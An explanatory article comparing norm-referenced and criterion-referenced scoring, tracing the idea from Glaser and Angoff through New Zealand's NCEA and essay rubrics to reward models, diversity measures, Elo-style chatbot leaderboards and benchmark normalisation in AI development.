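# Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scoring in AI benchmarks and reward models

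## Two ways to give a score meaning, and how scores shape a language model

A score means little until someone compares it with something. A norm-referenced score gets its meaning from comparison with a group of other test takers, models or responses, called the norm group. A criterion-referenced score gets its meaning from a described body of skill or a set standard, whatever others achieve. Both terms come from the testing of people. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both kinds of score to compare models and to train them.

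When a scorer judges responses by comparing them with typical ones, a model trained on those scores may or may not become typical itself. That depends on whether the scorer rewards a response for resembling the typical one or for being better than it.

### Where the distinction comes from

Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War, according to the educational testing specialist James Popham in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). Examiners compared each trainee's score with the scores of earlier trainees, the norm group. This suited the military, which had a limited number of places and wanted the strongest applicants. It could identify them by percentile, the share of the norm group that a person outscores.

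After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students worked through material in small steps, got feedback at once and had to complete each step before going on. The designers kept revising the material until it worked, often for essentially everyone. Scores then bunched at the top of the scale, and percentiles lost their use because a teacher couldn't tell what students had learned by ranking near-perfect scores against each other.

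In 1963 Glaser proposed another way to read a score. He wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, *Limited aspects of reality*, 2013). The absolute standard was based on a picture of learning as a line from no proficiency to perfect performance, with particular behaviours at each point. A student's place on the line indicates what the student can and cannot do, and that reading is "independent of reference to the performance of others" (quoted in Glass, *Standards and Criteria*, 1976). An earlier chapter by Glaser and David Klaus used the example of a machinist, whose grade of apprentice, journeyman or master stands for specific tasks that a person at that grade can perform.

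Popham argues that only the interpretation of a score can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, although people commonly apply these terms to tests. Suppose a class studies 250 hard words over a year and then takes a spelling test on a sample of them, and one student spells 90 percent correctly. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, the student has mastered about 90 percent of the 250 words. Under a norm-referenced interpretation, the same score might put the student at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spelled.

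Popham also corrects a misreading of the word "criterion", which refers to the domain, here the 250 words, and not to the pass mark (or cut score) that a school may set at 90 percent. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* traces the confusion to Glaser's own article, which defined the new measures by an absolute standard and then described that standard in terms of behaviour. Glass puts more of the blame on later writers, including Popham, who mixed Glaser's idea with the educator Robert Mager's advice to state a minimum acceptable performance for every lesson. Popham concedes that a 1969 article he wrote with a colleague did not clearly choose between the two meanings.

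Both corrections also apply to AI. A developer can read one benchmark result as a rank among models or as the share of a described set of tasks that the model can do. A threshold alone does not make a score criterion-referenced. If a developer accepts every response that scores above 0.8 on some measure of popularity, the threshold is fixed, but it does not correspond to any described skill.

### Rank, resemblance and standard

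Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence metaphor about time, at most twenty words long and built on a concrete object. Of the ten responses, eight compare time to a river, one to a pickpocket and one to a glacier.

A judge who ranks the ten responses by quality puts the glacier second, and that rank is a norm-referenced score. A program that scores each response by its closeness to the average of the ten puts the glacier near the bottom, because the average is close to the river responses. This score is also norm-referenced, because it depends on the group, but it rewards resemblance rather than quality. A checker who uses the user's list finds that the glacier is one sentence and names a concrete object, but misses the length requirement at twenty-six words. It meets two of the three requirements, and would do so however good or bad the other nine responses were.

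Rank rises with quality, whereas resemblance to the norm group peaks at the group's average. If ten responses have quality marks of 1 through 10, one each, the response marked 5 ranks above four others and the response marked 9 ranks above eight. A model trained on rank is therefore rewarded for moving from 5 to 9, and again for moving to 10. A model trained on resemblance is rewarded for moving toward the average, 5.5, and a response four marks above that loses as much as one four marks below. If q is quality and F(q) is the share of the norm group with lower quality, rank is F(q), which never falls as q rises, while resemblance is something like −|q − average|.

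This argument assumes that the judge ranks responses by quality. If the judge prefers familiar phrasing for its own sake, the rivers will rank higher than their quality warrants, and a model trained to rank highly will drift toward rivers. But that drift comes from the judge's taste, not from the comparison, and the same judge would cause it by scoring each response out of ten. Comparison also has a weakness of its own, which Glaser ran into. When all ten responses are excellent, a ranking must still place one above another, and something trivial may decide the order.

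### Why the mode is a better notion than the mean

Describing the danger as a slide toward the "corpus mean", the average of the text that a model learned from, is imprecise because sentences don't have an average the way numbers do. Even an average of numbers can be an answer that nobody gave. If half of a group codes a coin toss as 1 and half codes it as 0, the average is 0.5. Similarly, nobody would write a sentence halfway between one about a river and one about a pickpocket.

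A narrow model too often produces the mode, the most probable kind of response. The mode here is a kind of response rather than an exact sentence because any exact sentence of some length is improbable, while a great many sentences compare time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4 percent (some responses offered several metaphors), followed by a long tail of rarer ones. An average would not reveal this pattern of a strong mode with other answers still present.

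*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes mode collapse as a model's output concentrating on the dominant modes of its training data and weakening, distorting or dropping the rest. But a strong mode alone does not prove collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that favours it may be faithfully reproducing human habit. The middle of a corpus is also not neutral, although the word "mean" suggests it is. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), models narrow toward the norms and perspectives of English-speaking, wealthier populations in the Global North.

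Researchers usually measure a single text by its typicality, meaning how predictable it is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and typicality is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. A text full of expected words scores close to zero, and surprising words make the score more negative.

### From base model to assistant

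Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result, the base model, continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. The training stages that turn a base model into an assistant are called post-training.

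Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers show the model questions with good answers and train it, again by next-token prediction, to produce such answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples. This stage directly rewards resemblance to chosen examples rather than to text in general. In principle, it need not narrow the model to the most common answer. If the examples answer one question in five different ways, the best prediction gives each way a probability that matches how often it appears.

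Next, people compare responses to the same prompt and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the choices. A reward model's number is norm-referenced in origin, although it looks absolute, because it summarises many comparisons between responses and isn't based on a description of skill.

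In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the responses, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring ones more probable. Unlike fine-tuning, this stage gives the model no particular answer to copy. Because the reward only approximates what people want, too much optimization can produce responses that score well but are not good. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. They write the penalty's weight as β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model but limits how much training can raise the reward.

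Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, is a simpler method with the same goal. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that DPO trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using a loss much like that of supervised training. The assistant learns to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, so the training signal is still a comparison between two responses.

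Developers can also reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. This verifiable reward is criterion-referenced, because a correct answer earns it regardless of how many other responses are correct. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that mix all of these methods. In some, developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. An assistant trained on such a mix has learned from both kinds of score, and nobody can tell from its answers alone which kind produced a particular habit.

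### How researchers measure variety

Showing that a model has become more typical requires measuring how much its responses differ. Researchers usually do this with sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of several hundred numbers or more that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

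These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a pickpocket can therefore score 0.7 merely because both are short metaphors about time. A better baseline is the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.657 between answers from two different people and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. The gap appeared in all 13 languages studied, and also when the researchers compared short runs of characters instead of embeddings, so it does not seem to be an artefact of one embedding model.

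Average similarity is easy to compute but crude. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed an alternative that measures the effective number of distinct responses. The researcher fills a table K with the similarity of every pair among n responses, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which describe how the sample is spread across independent directions of difference. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). It equals 1 if all the responses are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.

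A sample of 90 identical rivers and 10 identical pickpockets, with no similarity between the two groups, has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Vendi score of about 1.4. An even split would score 2. As the number of equally common kinds goes from two to four to eight, the Vendi score doubles each time, while average dissimilarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to about 0.88. A score near 2 can come from two equal groups or from one dominant group with a scatter of rare ones, so it helps to also know the share of the most common answer.

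The choice of diversity measure can change a finding. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items with a known order of diversity. They separately varied the number of kinds of item, how evenly items were split among them and how far apart the kinds were. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, and its agreement with the true order was about half as strong on real Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. Graph Entropy did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score next. Their collections spanned dozens of topics, whereas studies of assistants often compare a few dozen answers to one prompt, so the ranking of measures may not transfer exactly. The results are still a reason for caution about findings that rest on average similarity alone.

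### The links in the claim

Someone who holds that scoring against typical responses makes models typical, and that fixed standards are the cure, needs several things to be true.

A scorer has a typicality bias if it favours typical text for being typical. Evidence of this bias has to come from pairs of responses of equal quality, because when raters often choose the more predictable response, the reason may be that it contains fewer mistakes.

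Training then has to amplify the preference, and there is reason to expect that it does. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the river to the glacier. A model that copied the raters would choose the glacier 45 percent of the time, but a model that maximises the reward would choose the river every time, unless the KL penalty or something else prevents this. A loss of variety after training is weak evidence of this amplification until someone checks which outputs were lost. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that on some tasks nearly all of the lost variety came from removing errors, while on others most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike.

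Finally, a fixed standard has to avoid the pull toward rivers. If it asks only for one sentence and a concrete object, the river and the glacier tie, so the score doesn't push a model toward either. A model that settled on rivers for some other reason would not lose points. But a standard that requires a familiar image will favor rivers just as a biased judge would, and if a requirement is vague, such as "vivid", someone still has to decide whether a response meets it.

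## School and licensing examinations

In the 1960s, educators took up the idea that scoring students against fixed standards would solve the problems of scoring them against each other. New Zealand later rebuilt its school examinations around this idea. Examinations of people therefore offer a long record of both kinds of scoring in use.

### Why ranking tests drop easy questions

A test that ranks candidates needs questions that spread out their scores. When a share p of candidates answers a one-mark question correctly, the variance of the marks on that question is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the candidates answer correctly. It is zero when everyone does, and the question then adds one mark to every total without changing the order.

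Makers of ranking tests therefore try questions out on a sample of people and keep the ones that spread out their scores. Glass describes two questions from the Stanford Reading Test, in which second-graders hear a word and mark it on the page. In the norm group, 88 percent picked out "girl" from "goal", "girl" and "grill", but only 56 percent picked out "firm" from "firm", "form" and "farm". Both questions test the same spelling pattern. By the formula, "firm" has a variance of about 0.25 and "girl" about 0.11, so a test maker with room for only one has reason to choose "firm".

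In *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1969), James Popham and Theodore Husek explained why ranking tests can drop important questions when teaching works. Suppose every trainee nurse learns to check a patient's name before giving a drug. A question about it no longer separates the trainees, so a ranking test drops it, although few things on the course matter more. Popham and Husek argued that a criterion-referenced test should keep such a question as long as it reflects the skill the test is meant to cover. They also warned that the usual statistics of test quality depend on how much scores vary. If a class has mastered everything, those statistics can be near zero, and an examiner who trusted them would throw away a sound test.

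As with any ranking by quality, candidates have no reason to become typical. The test's content suffers, however, because each revision moves it away from what everyone has learned and toward whatever still separates people.

### How a percentile holds steady while skill falls

The norm group can also change over time. Suppose scores in one grade were normally distributed before schools closed in 2020, with a median of 480 and a standard deviation of 50, and that the closures lowered every student's score by 10 points. A student who would have scored 480 now scores 470. Against the old norms, she is at about the 42nd percentile, and her teacher can see the loss. Against norms collected after most schools had reopened in 2021, 470 is the median, so she is at the 50th percentile, where she would have been without the pandemic. *Keeping Pace Versus Gaining Ground* (Quesen, 2023) illustrates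 this effect with sketched curves rather than measured scores, and doesn't estimate its size.

Growth norms have the same weakness, since they compare a student's progress with that of other students. Quesen describes a hypothetical student who stays on the 60th-percentile path every year but meets the state's proficiency standard only in some years, because the state bases that standard on the curriculum rather than on other students' progress.

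Examiners can prevent this drift by scoring later students against the 2019 norm group. Later students' scores can then all rise or all fall, as they could against a fixed standard.

### Setting a cut score by the Angoff method

Defining the skills an exam covers does not determine how much skill a candidate needs to pass, so a board that licenses pharmacists must also set a cut score, the minimum passing score. One of the most common methods for setting it comes from a 1971 chapter by William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service. The version most people now use appeared in a footnote, according to Ricker's *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006).

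A panel of judges pictures borderline candidates, people who would only just deserve to pass. Each judge, working alone, estimates how many of 100 such candidates would answer each question correctly. Adding up a judge's estimates as proportions gives the average mark that judge expects borderline candidates to get. The panel's cut score is the mean of the judges' totals.

Here are two judges and a test of four questions:

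| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The cut score is 2.5, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass. The judges' disagreement makes no difference on a test this short, because either judge's total alone would set the same requirement. On a test of 100 questions, the same disagreement would put their cut scores at 70 and 55.

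The method adjusts for difficulty, which a flat rule such as "75 percent correct" does not. If the board replaces question 1 with a harder one that the judges put at 0.3, the cut score falls to 1.9 and two correct answers are enough to pass. This works only if the judges can tell how hard a question is. To improve their estimates, panels commonly hold two or three rounds with discussion in between, and before the last round the organisers may show them how real candidates did.

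### Is the standard arbitrary?

Glass's colleagues had told him how they set cut scores. One required two-thirds of the answers to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", another required 70 percent, and a third insisted on 90. None of them seemed to care whether the questions would be easy or obscure.

Glass was also dissatisfied with methods that do take difficulty into account. His main evidence was a 1976 experiment by Barbara Andrews and James Hecht, in which the same eight judges set two standards for a 180-question professional examination. They set one with Robert Ebel's method, which Glass considered essentially equivalent to Angoff's. They set the other with Leo Nedelsky's method, in which judges cross out the answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. Ebel's method put the cut score at 69 percent and Nedelsky's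 at 46 percent. Assuming a bell-shaped spread of scores around 90 out of 180, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass by Ebel's standard and 63 percent by Nedelsky's.

The gap is alarming, but some of it comes from a known fault in Nedelsky's method. If a judge leaves two answers standing, the candidate's chance of answering correctly is set at 50 percent, and crossing out one more raises it to 100, so the judge can't choose a value in between. Shepard notes in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* that studies have consistently found that this method sets lower standards than others based on judging the questions. Ricker also cites a 1991 comparison of Angoff's method with six other procedures, in which all the cut scores fell within the test's margin of error. In that study, however, methods based on judging the content, including Angoff's, produced more wrong decisions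 about who should pass.

Glass's deeper objection was to the idea of minimal competence itself. In 1927 a critic showed that poisons have no "minimal lethal dose", the term toxicologists had used for an amount that would kill nearly every animal of a species when a slightly smaller amount would kill none. Glass argued that there is likewise no typing speed below which nobody can work as a secretary, and that any speed an examiner picks will have exceptions. He wanted educators to stop setting cut scores and to ask whether performance was rising or falling.

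Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven joined him in arguing that flawed standards are better than none, since someone will often have to decide who passes anyway. Shepard accepts only part of this, because careful judgement doesn't remove the error near the cut score, where candidates just above and just below are practically the same. A board still has to show that having a standard does more good than the wrong decisions do harm. She thinks the decision to set a standard should depend on how the scores will be used. A licensing board has to pass some people and fail others, but a district evaluating its mathematics programme can look at the whole range of scores without a cut score.

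Glass's remedy suits the large-scale assessments that prompted his work, where officials want to know whether a school system is improving. It doesn't help a board decide whether to license a pharmacist, because an applicant can improve a great deal and still be unsafe.

### Norms inside the criteria

A standard that judges agree on may still rest on a comparison with other people. Glass found that California set the passing score on its High School Proficiency Examination at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, and that Arizona required a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units". That level is defined as the median score of ninth-graders in September, although it sounds like a description of skill.

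Nash (2005), in *A Change of Direction for NCEA*, sees norms behind whole curricula as well. New Zealand's mathematics syllabus expected ten-year-olds to know that 43 × 8 = 344 is equivalent to 344 ÷ 8 = 43. Nash argues that it did so because teachers or trials had established that most children of that age could learn it. Angoff himself held that norms underlie most criteria, according to No More Marking, a British company that runs essay assessments for schools.

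His own method illustrates this. A judge who has never met a candidate can't estimate what a borderline one would do, so the estimates must rely on experience with real candidates. Panels that see performance data use it openly. In a 1988 study that Ricker describes, judges used such data about a quarter of the time and changed their estimates only slightly on average, mostly where their first guess had been very high or very low. Ricker points out that nobody can check whether a cut score is realistic without data, but that if the judges agree only because they have all seen the same data, the panel adds little judgement of its own.

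Passing still doesn't depend on a candidate's rank. Once the panel has set the cut score at 2.5, a candidate with three correct answers passes even if everyone else gets four. Judges can also deliberately depart from the norm. When they judge the questions alone, they can decide what candidates should know regardless of what candidates know now, which Shepard considers a strength. The borderline candidate is a kind of typical person, but candidates have no reason to resemble one, because a candidate who answers every question correctly also passes.

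### What happened in New Zealand

Between 2002 and 2004 New Zealand introduced the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), in which students earn grades by meeting described standards. Officials no longer scaled marks to fit a planned distribution.

Pass rates swung in both directions from one year to the next, although No More Marking describes the outcome as a dramatic fall. Nash reports that more than 5,000 candidates earned the top grade, "excellent", on one mathematics standard in 2002, and only 70 did in 2003. The Employers & Manufacturers Association (Northern), a business lobby, analysed the qualifications authority's own data in *Employers misled by NZQA across all NCEA results* (2005). Between 2003 and 2004, changes in pass rates ranged from a rise of 37 percent to a fall of 31 percent, and only about a third of 152 standards stayed within 5 percent. The lobby was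 hostile to the new system, but its figures match the pattern Nash describes.

The crisis arose over Scholarship, a separate, harder examination for the strongest students, which candidates first sat in its new form in 2004. NZ Herald's *Highest pass rates in Maori and Chinese subjects* gives pass rates of 75 percent in Māori, 38.3 percent in English and 24.9 percent in calculus. Pass rates in most of the sciences were below 10 percent, and nobody passed physical education. Those who passed made up 1.7 percent of everyone studying at the top level of NCEA, whereas the previous system had given scholarships to 3 to 4 percent of its candidates.

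The overall fall is weak evidence about criterion-referencing, because the new examination was meant to be harder. A defender of the results made this point in the NZ Herald and added that the public was wrong to expect the same pass rate from a different standard. The differences between subjects are harder to excuse, though some have ordinary causes. The State Services Commission's *New Zealand Scholarship* (2005), which reports the findings of an official review, blames poor policy advice and poor implementation. For example, teachers had received only one sample examination per subject. The minister responsible added that native speakers had raised the results in some languages. But he named the end of scaling as one of the most significant factors, and said that the standards in physics, chemistry and biology might be unrealistically high.

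The main technical problem is that examiners are poor at predicting how hard a question will be, even when they know exactly which skill it tests. Glass cites a New Jersey assessment in which seventh-graders averaged 86 percent on addition set out vertically and 46 percent on addition set out horizontally. Two examination papers can fit the same description of a skill and differ that much in difficulty. Scaling had hidden such differences, but without it they affected the results directly.

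The government responded by bringing back norm-referencing. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to Scholarship Review* (2005) announced that about 2 to 3 percent of the students in each subject would receive a scholarship, and that markers would have to rank candidates. The government insisted that the examination was still standards-based, since students still had to meet the standard. A quota can steady the number of passes, but it can't fix an examination set at the wrong difficulty. The NZ Herald reported that in the next year's calculus examination, a mark of 18 percent was enough to pass, and 227 of the 970 candidates scored zero. NZQA, the qualifications authority, still uses a mixed system, giving Scholarship to the top 3 percent of each subject's cohort, provided that they meet the standard. In 2025 the share was 2.96 percent in physics and 2.88 percent in English.

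For ordinary NCEA examinations, the authority publishes an expected range of results for every externally assessed standard, based partly on past years. Markers use the range to check whether a paper was easier or harder than before. NZQA's *Myth 8 Profiles of Expected Performance (PEPs)* denies that this is norm-referencing, because the ranges are indicators and results may fall outside them. Nash disagrees, and regards the authority's re-marking of about a dozen papers in 2005 as an expensive way to fill a quota. He also predicted that it would hide any real improvement, since examiners would take a jump in good answers as a sign of overly generous marking.

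Both have a point. A range that draws on earlier candidates is a norm, whatever the authority calls it, but it is looser than a quota if results can fall outside it. National attainment was still rising in 2014, according to NZQA's *Annual Report on NCEA and New Zealand Scholarship Data and Statistics (2014)*. The rise doesn't refute Nash, because schools mark much of NCEA themselves and the ranges don't apply to that part.

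### Marking essays

An examiner can try out an arithmetic question in advance, but with essays, markers disagree even about what the criterion means. No More Marking gives the example of "can use vocabulary with originality and flair", which two markers may apply quite differently to the same page.

Schools usually score essays against a rubric, a list of stated criteria that are often weighted. A rubric for a persuasive essay might give up to five marks each for argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar, with a description of what earns each mark. Examiners train markers on sample essays until the markers' scores agree.

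In comparative judgement, a marker decides which of two essays is better without using a list of criteria, then moves on to another pair. A computer uses many markers' decisions to place the essays on a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the foundations for this method in 1927. Examiners now often use the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that connects people's choices to a reward model's scores. If essays A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a marker prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Markers should therefore prefer A about 73 percent of the time if it scores one point higher than B, and about 88 percent of the time if it scores two points higher.

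The resulting score is norm-referenced because it describes an essay's place among the others in the pool. Examiners can tie it to a fixed standard by adding graded essays from earlier years to the pool.

Markers can reach high agreement this way, but it takes many comparisons. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (2019), Verhavert and colleagues combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect, takes 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. At 12 comparisons per essay, a class of thirty essays requires 180 decisions, because each decision counts for two essays. Some published reliabilities are too high. Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that when software pairs essays with similar scores as marking proceeds, even simulated markers who decide at random can appear reliable.

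Comparative judgement leaves room for a good essay of a kind nobody foresaw, because markers don't score against a list of criteria. It doesn't protect against markers who share a taste for long essays or familiar structures. Rubrics carry a different risk. Linda Mabry argued in *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) that they make writing uniform as well as scoring. If marks depend on a clear thesis, supporting points and a conclusion, teachers will teach that plan, and a student who has something to say in another form will lose marks. On her account, the rubric, which is a fixed standard, pushes writers toward a typical product.

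Mabry supported her case with argument and examples rather than a controlled comparison. The best field evidence on her side comes from George Hillocks, who interviewed teachers and administrators in five American states for *The Testing Trap* (2002). In Illinois, where students wrote a short timed essay, he found that the state test had entrenched the five-paragraph essay in classrooms. He thought much better of Kentucky, where students submitted portfolios containing several kinds of writing. Both states scored writing against published criteria, so the use of rubrics can't explain the difference. Timed essays and a narrow idea of good structure probably did more harm.

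Most research in favour of rubrics doesn't test whether they make pupils' essays more alike. Heidi Andrade and colleagues reported in *Putting Rubrics to the Test* (2008) that primary school pupils wrote better-scoring pieces after they had studied a model text, listed what made it good and checked their own drafts against a rubric. But the researchers also scored the writing with a rubric, so scores could have risen just as much if the whole class had adopted the same plan. Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson reviewed the criticisms of rubrics in 2020 and concluded that many of them rested on anecdote or on poor uses of rubrics. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, and it leaves Mabry's charge unproven. A direct test would compare how much essays differ within classes that use a rubric and within classes that don't.

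In 2005, New Zealand's examiners found a related fault in three English standards. The marking schedule for questions on an unfamiliar text had been too specific, and the acting head of the authority said that this had set the cut-off too high. Examiners could then correct the schedule. Nash points out that they discovered the fault because they had begun to monitor what share of candidates reached each grade.

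## Leaderboards and benchmarks that rank models against each other or a standard

Chatbot leaderboards rank language models by comparative judgement, the method some examiners use for essays. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before learning the models' names.

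### From votes to ratings

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, written on the Elo scale used in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)). A lead of 100 points gives A about a 64 percent chance of winning, a lead of 200 gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. The essay markers' formula is the same, except that one point on their scale equals about 174 Elo points.

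Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It predicts that A would beat C 76 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them, so an arena can rank a long list of models without trying every pairing. If visitors do compare A with C and A wins only 60 percent of the votes, no three ratings fit all the results exactly, so the published ratings only approximate them.

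Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the scale has to be set by convention. When Reflection built an in-house arena while developing Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, it set the rating of a rival model, GLM 5.2, at 1,000. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the arena used a model as the judge instead of human visitors. The judge compared each candidate's answers to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six anchor models, ranging from weak to strong. Beam's rating was about 1,044, which predicted that it would beat GLM 5.2 in 56.5 percent of comparisons. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 percent, close to the prediction, but this checks only one pair of models.

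How much a 100-point rating gain raises a model's win rate depends on how far ahead of or behind its opponent it already is. Changes to Beam's fine-tuning raised its rating at the start of reinforcement learning by about 100 points, which increased its implied win rate against GLM 5.2 from roughly 24 percent to 37 percent. The same gain would take a model that already led its opponent by 400 points from 91 percent to 95 percent.

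An arena rating is norm-referenced, but a model raises it by winning votes, not by resembling its opponents. The qualities that win votes can change. Every two weeks, Reflection had people rate fresh responses from Beam and comparable models on attributes such as correctness, coverage and focus. The ratings largely reflected a single underlying factor of quality, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But as Beam improved, the weights of the attributes shifted from early, weaker versions, where coverage counted most, to later ones, where focus counted more than before. Two models rated a few months apart can therefore earn the same rating for somewhat different strengths. Voters can also have their own preferences, such as for long answers.

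### A win rate against one baseline

AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, compares each candidate model with a single baseline model. Both answer the same 805 prompts, a judge model picks the better answer to each, and the candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A score of 50 percent means the judge picked each model's answers equally often. The first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Once strong models were beating it almost every time, the researchers replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo.

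Replacing the baseline changes every candidate's score, even though the candidates are the same. A model 400 Elo points above the old baseline wins 91 percent of comparisons against it. If the new baseline is 300 points stronger, the model's lead shrinks to 100 points and its score falls to 64 percent.

The baseline also determines which differences the test can detect. A second model, rated 500 points above the old baseline, would have scored 95 percent, 4 percentage points more than the first. Against the new baseline, the second model scores 76 percent and the first 64 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. For the same reason, makers of ranking exams prefer questions that about half the candidates can answer.

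Reflection ran into this problem while training Beam, when a judge compared each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model. When the fixed answers were too easy to beat, the score started near its ceiling and had little room to rise. Answers from mid-sized models remained useful for longer, but the score against them had also saturated by the end of training.

### How a moving reference changes a score

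Reflection also needed one number to summarise many benchmarks with different scales, so it rescaled each raw score s with the formula z = (s − f)/(h − f). The lower reference f is the score of a model that Beam was meant to match or exceed, and the upper reference h is the score of a stronger model that served as the current target. A model that scores f gets 0, and one that scores h gets 1.

With a lower reference of 40 and an upper reference of 80, a raw score of 70 becomes 30/40, or 0.75. If a stronger target model raises the upper reference to 90, the same 70 becomes 30/50, or 0.60. Reflection moved the upper reference to stronger models during development, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats overall scores as directly comparable only when they use the same references.

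On a single benchmark, the new reference can't change the order of two models, because the formula still gives the higher raw score the higher z. Once Reflection averages several benchmarks, it can. Here is an invented case with two models, P and Q, and two benchmarks that both start with references of 40 and 80:

| | Raw scores | Average z | Average z after the first benchmark's upper reference rises to 90 |
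|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70 and 50 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Model Q | 58 and 60 | 0.475 | 0.430 |

P leads at first, but Q leads after the change, even though neither model's answers have changed. Raising the reference made each raw point worth less on the first benchmark, where P had its advantage. The effect is larger when the two references are close together. A raw point is worth 0.025 with references of 40 and 80, but 0.2 with references of 70 and 75, so a developer trying to raise the average has eight times as much reason to gain a point on the benchmark with the closer references. Reflection used its overall score as such a target.

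Other benchmarks avoid some of these effects. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the lower reference, but its upper reference is a preset "oracle" result instead of another model's score. When the two references are less than 0.10 apart, it uses the raw gain, because dividing by such a small gap would exaggerate a tiny improvement. *Scientist World* (2026), which measures methods built by models against those of published papers, froze its reference cohort of models at publication, much as examiners keep scoring new students against the 2019 norm group. This keeps the scale fixed, but a frozen cohort can become too easy to beat, as AlpacaEval's first baseline did.

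None of these formulas gives a model a higher score for being close to a reference than for exceeding it. In Reflection's version, a raw score of 90 against references of 40 and 80 becomes 1.25, because the company didn't cap scores at 1. The mathematical modeling benchmark does cap them, so a model that beats the oracle result gets the same score as one that matches it.

### Do AI systems form a population?

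A more basic objection to norms, which Burden (2024) makes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, is that there is no stable population of AI systems to measure a given system against. A percentile on an intelligence test has meaning because psychologists have tested large samples of a population that changes slowly. AI developers produce only a few systems at each scale before moving on to larger ones. Nobody knows whether training the same design twice on the same data would reliably give similar systems, or how much fine-tuning changes the answer.

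A question's difficulty also depends on who takes the test. In item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, a question counts as hard if many people in the population get it wrong. If the test takers are AI systems that change every few months, the question's difficulty may change too often to be useful.

Burden wants evaluators to move toward criterion-referenced measures. A score of 80 percent on a set of mazes suggests that a system is better than one that scores 50 percent, but both may be poor if the mazes were trivial. Evaluators could instead report the largest maze that a system solves reliably, which wouldn't change if the test contained more easy mazes or if a rival improved. Burden concedes that criterion-referenced measures require a much better understanding of the property being measured. Larger mazes are clearly harder, but there is no agreed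 scale for intelligence.

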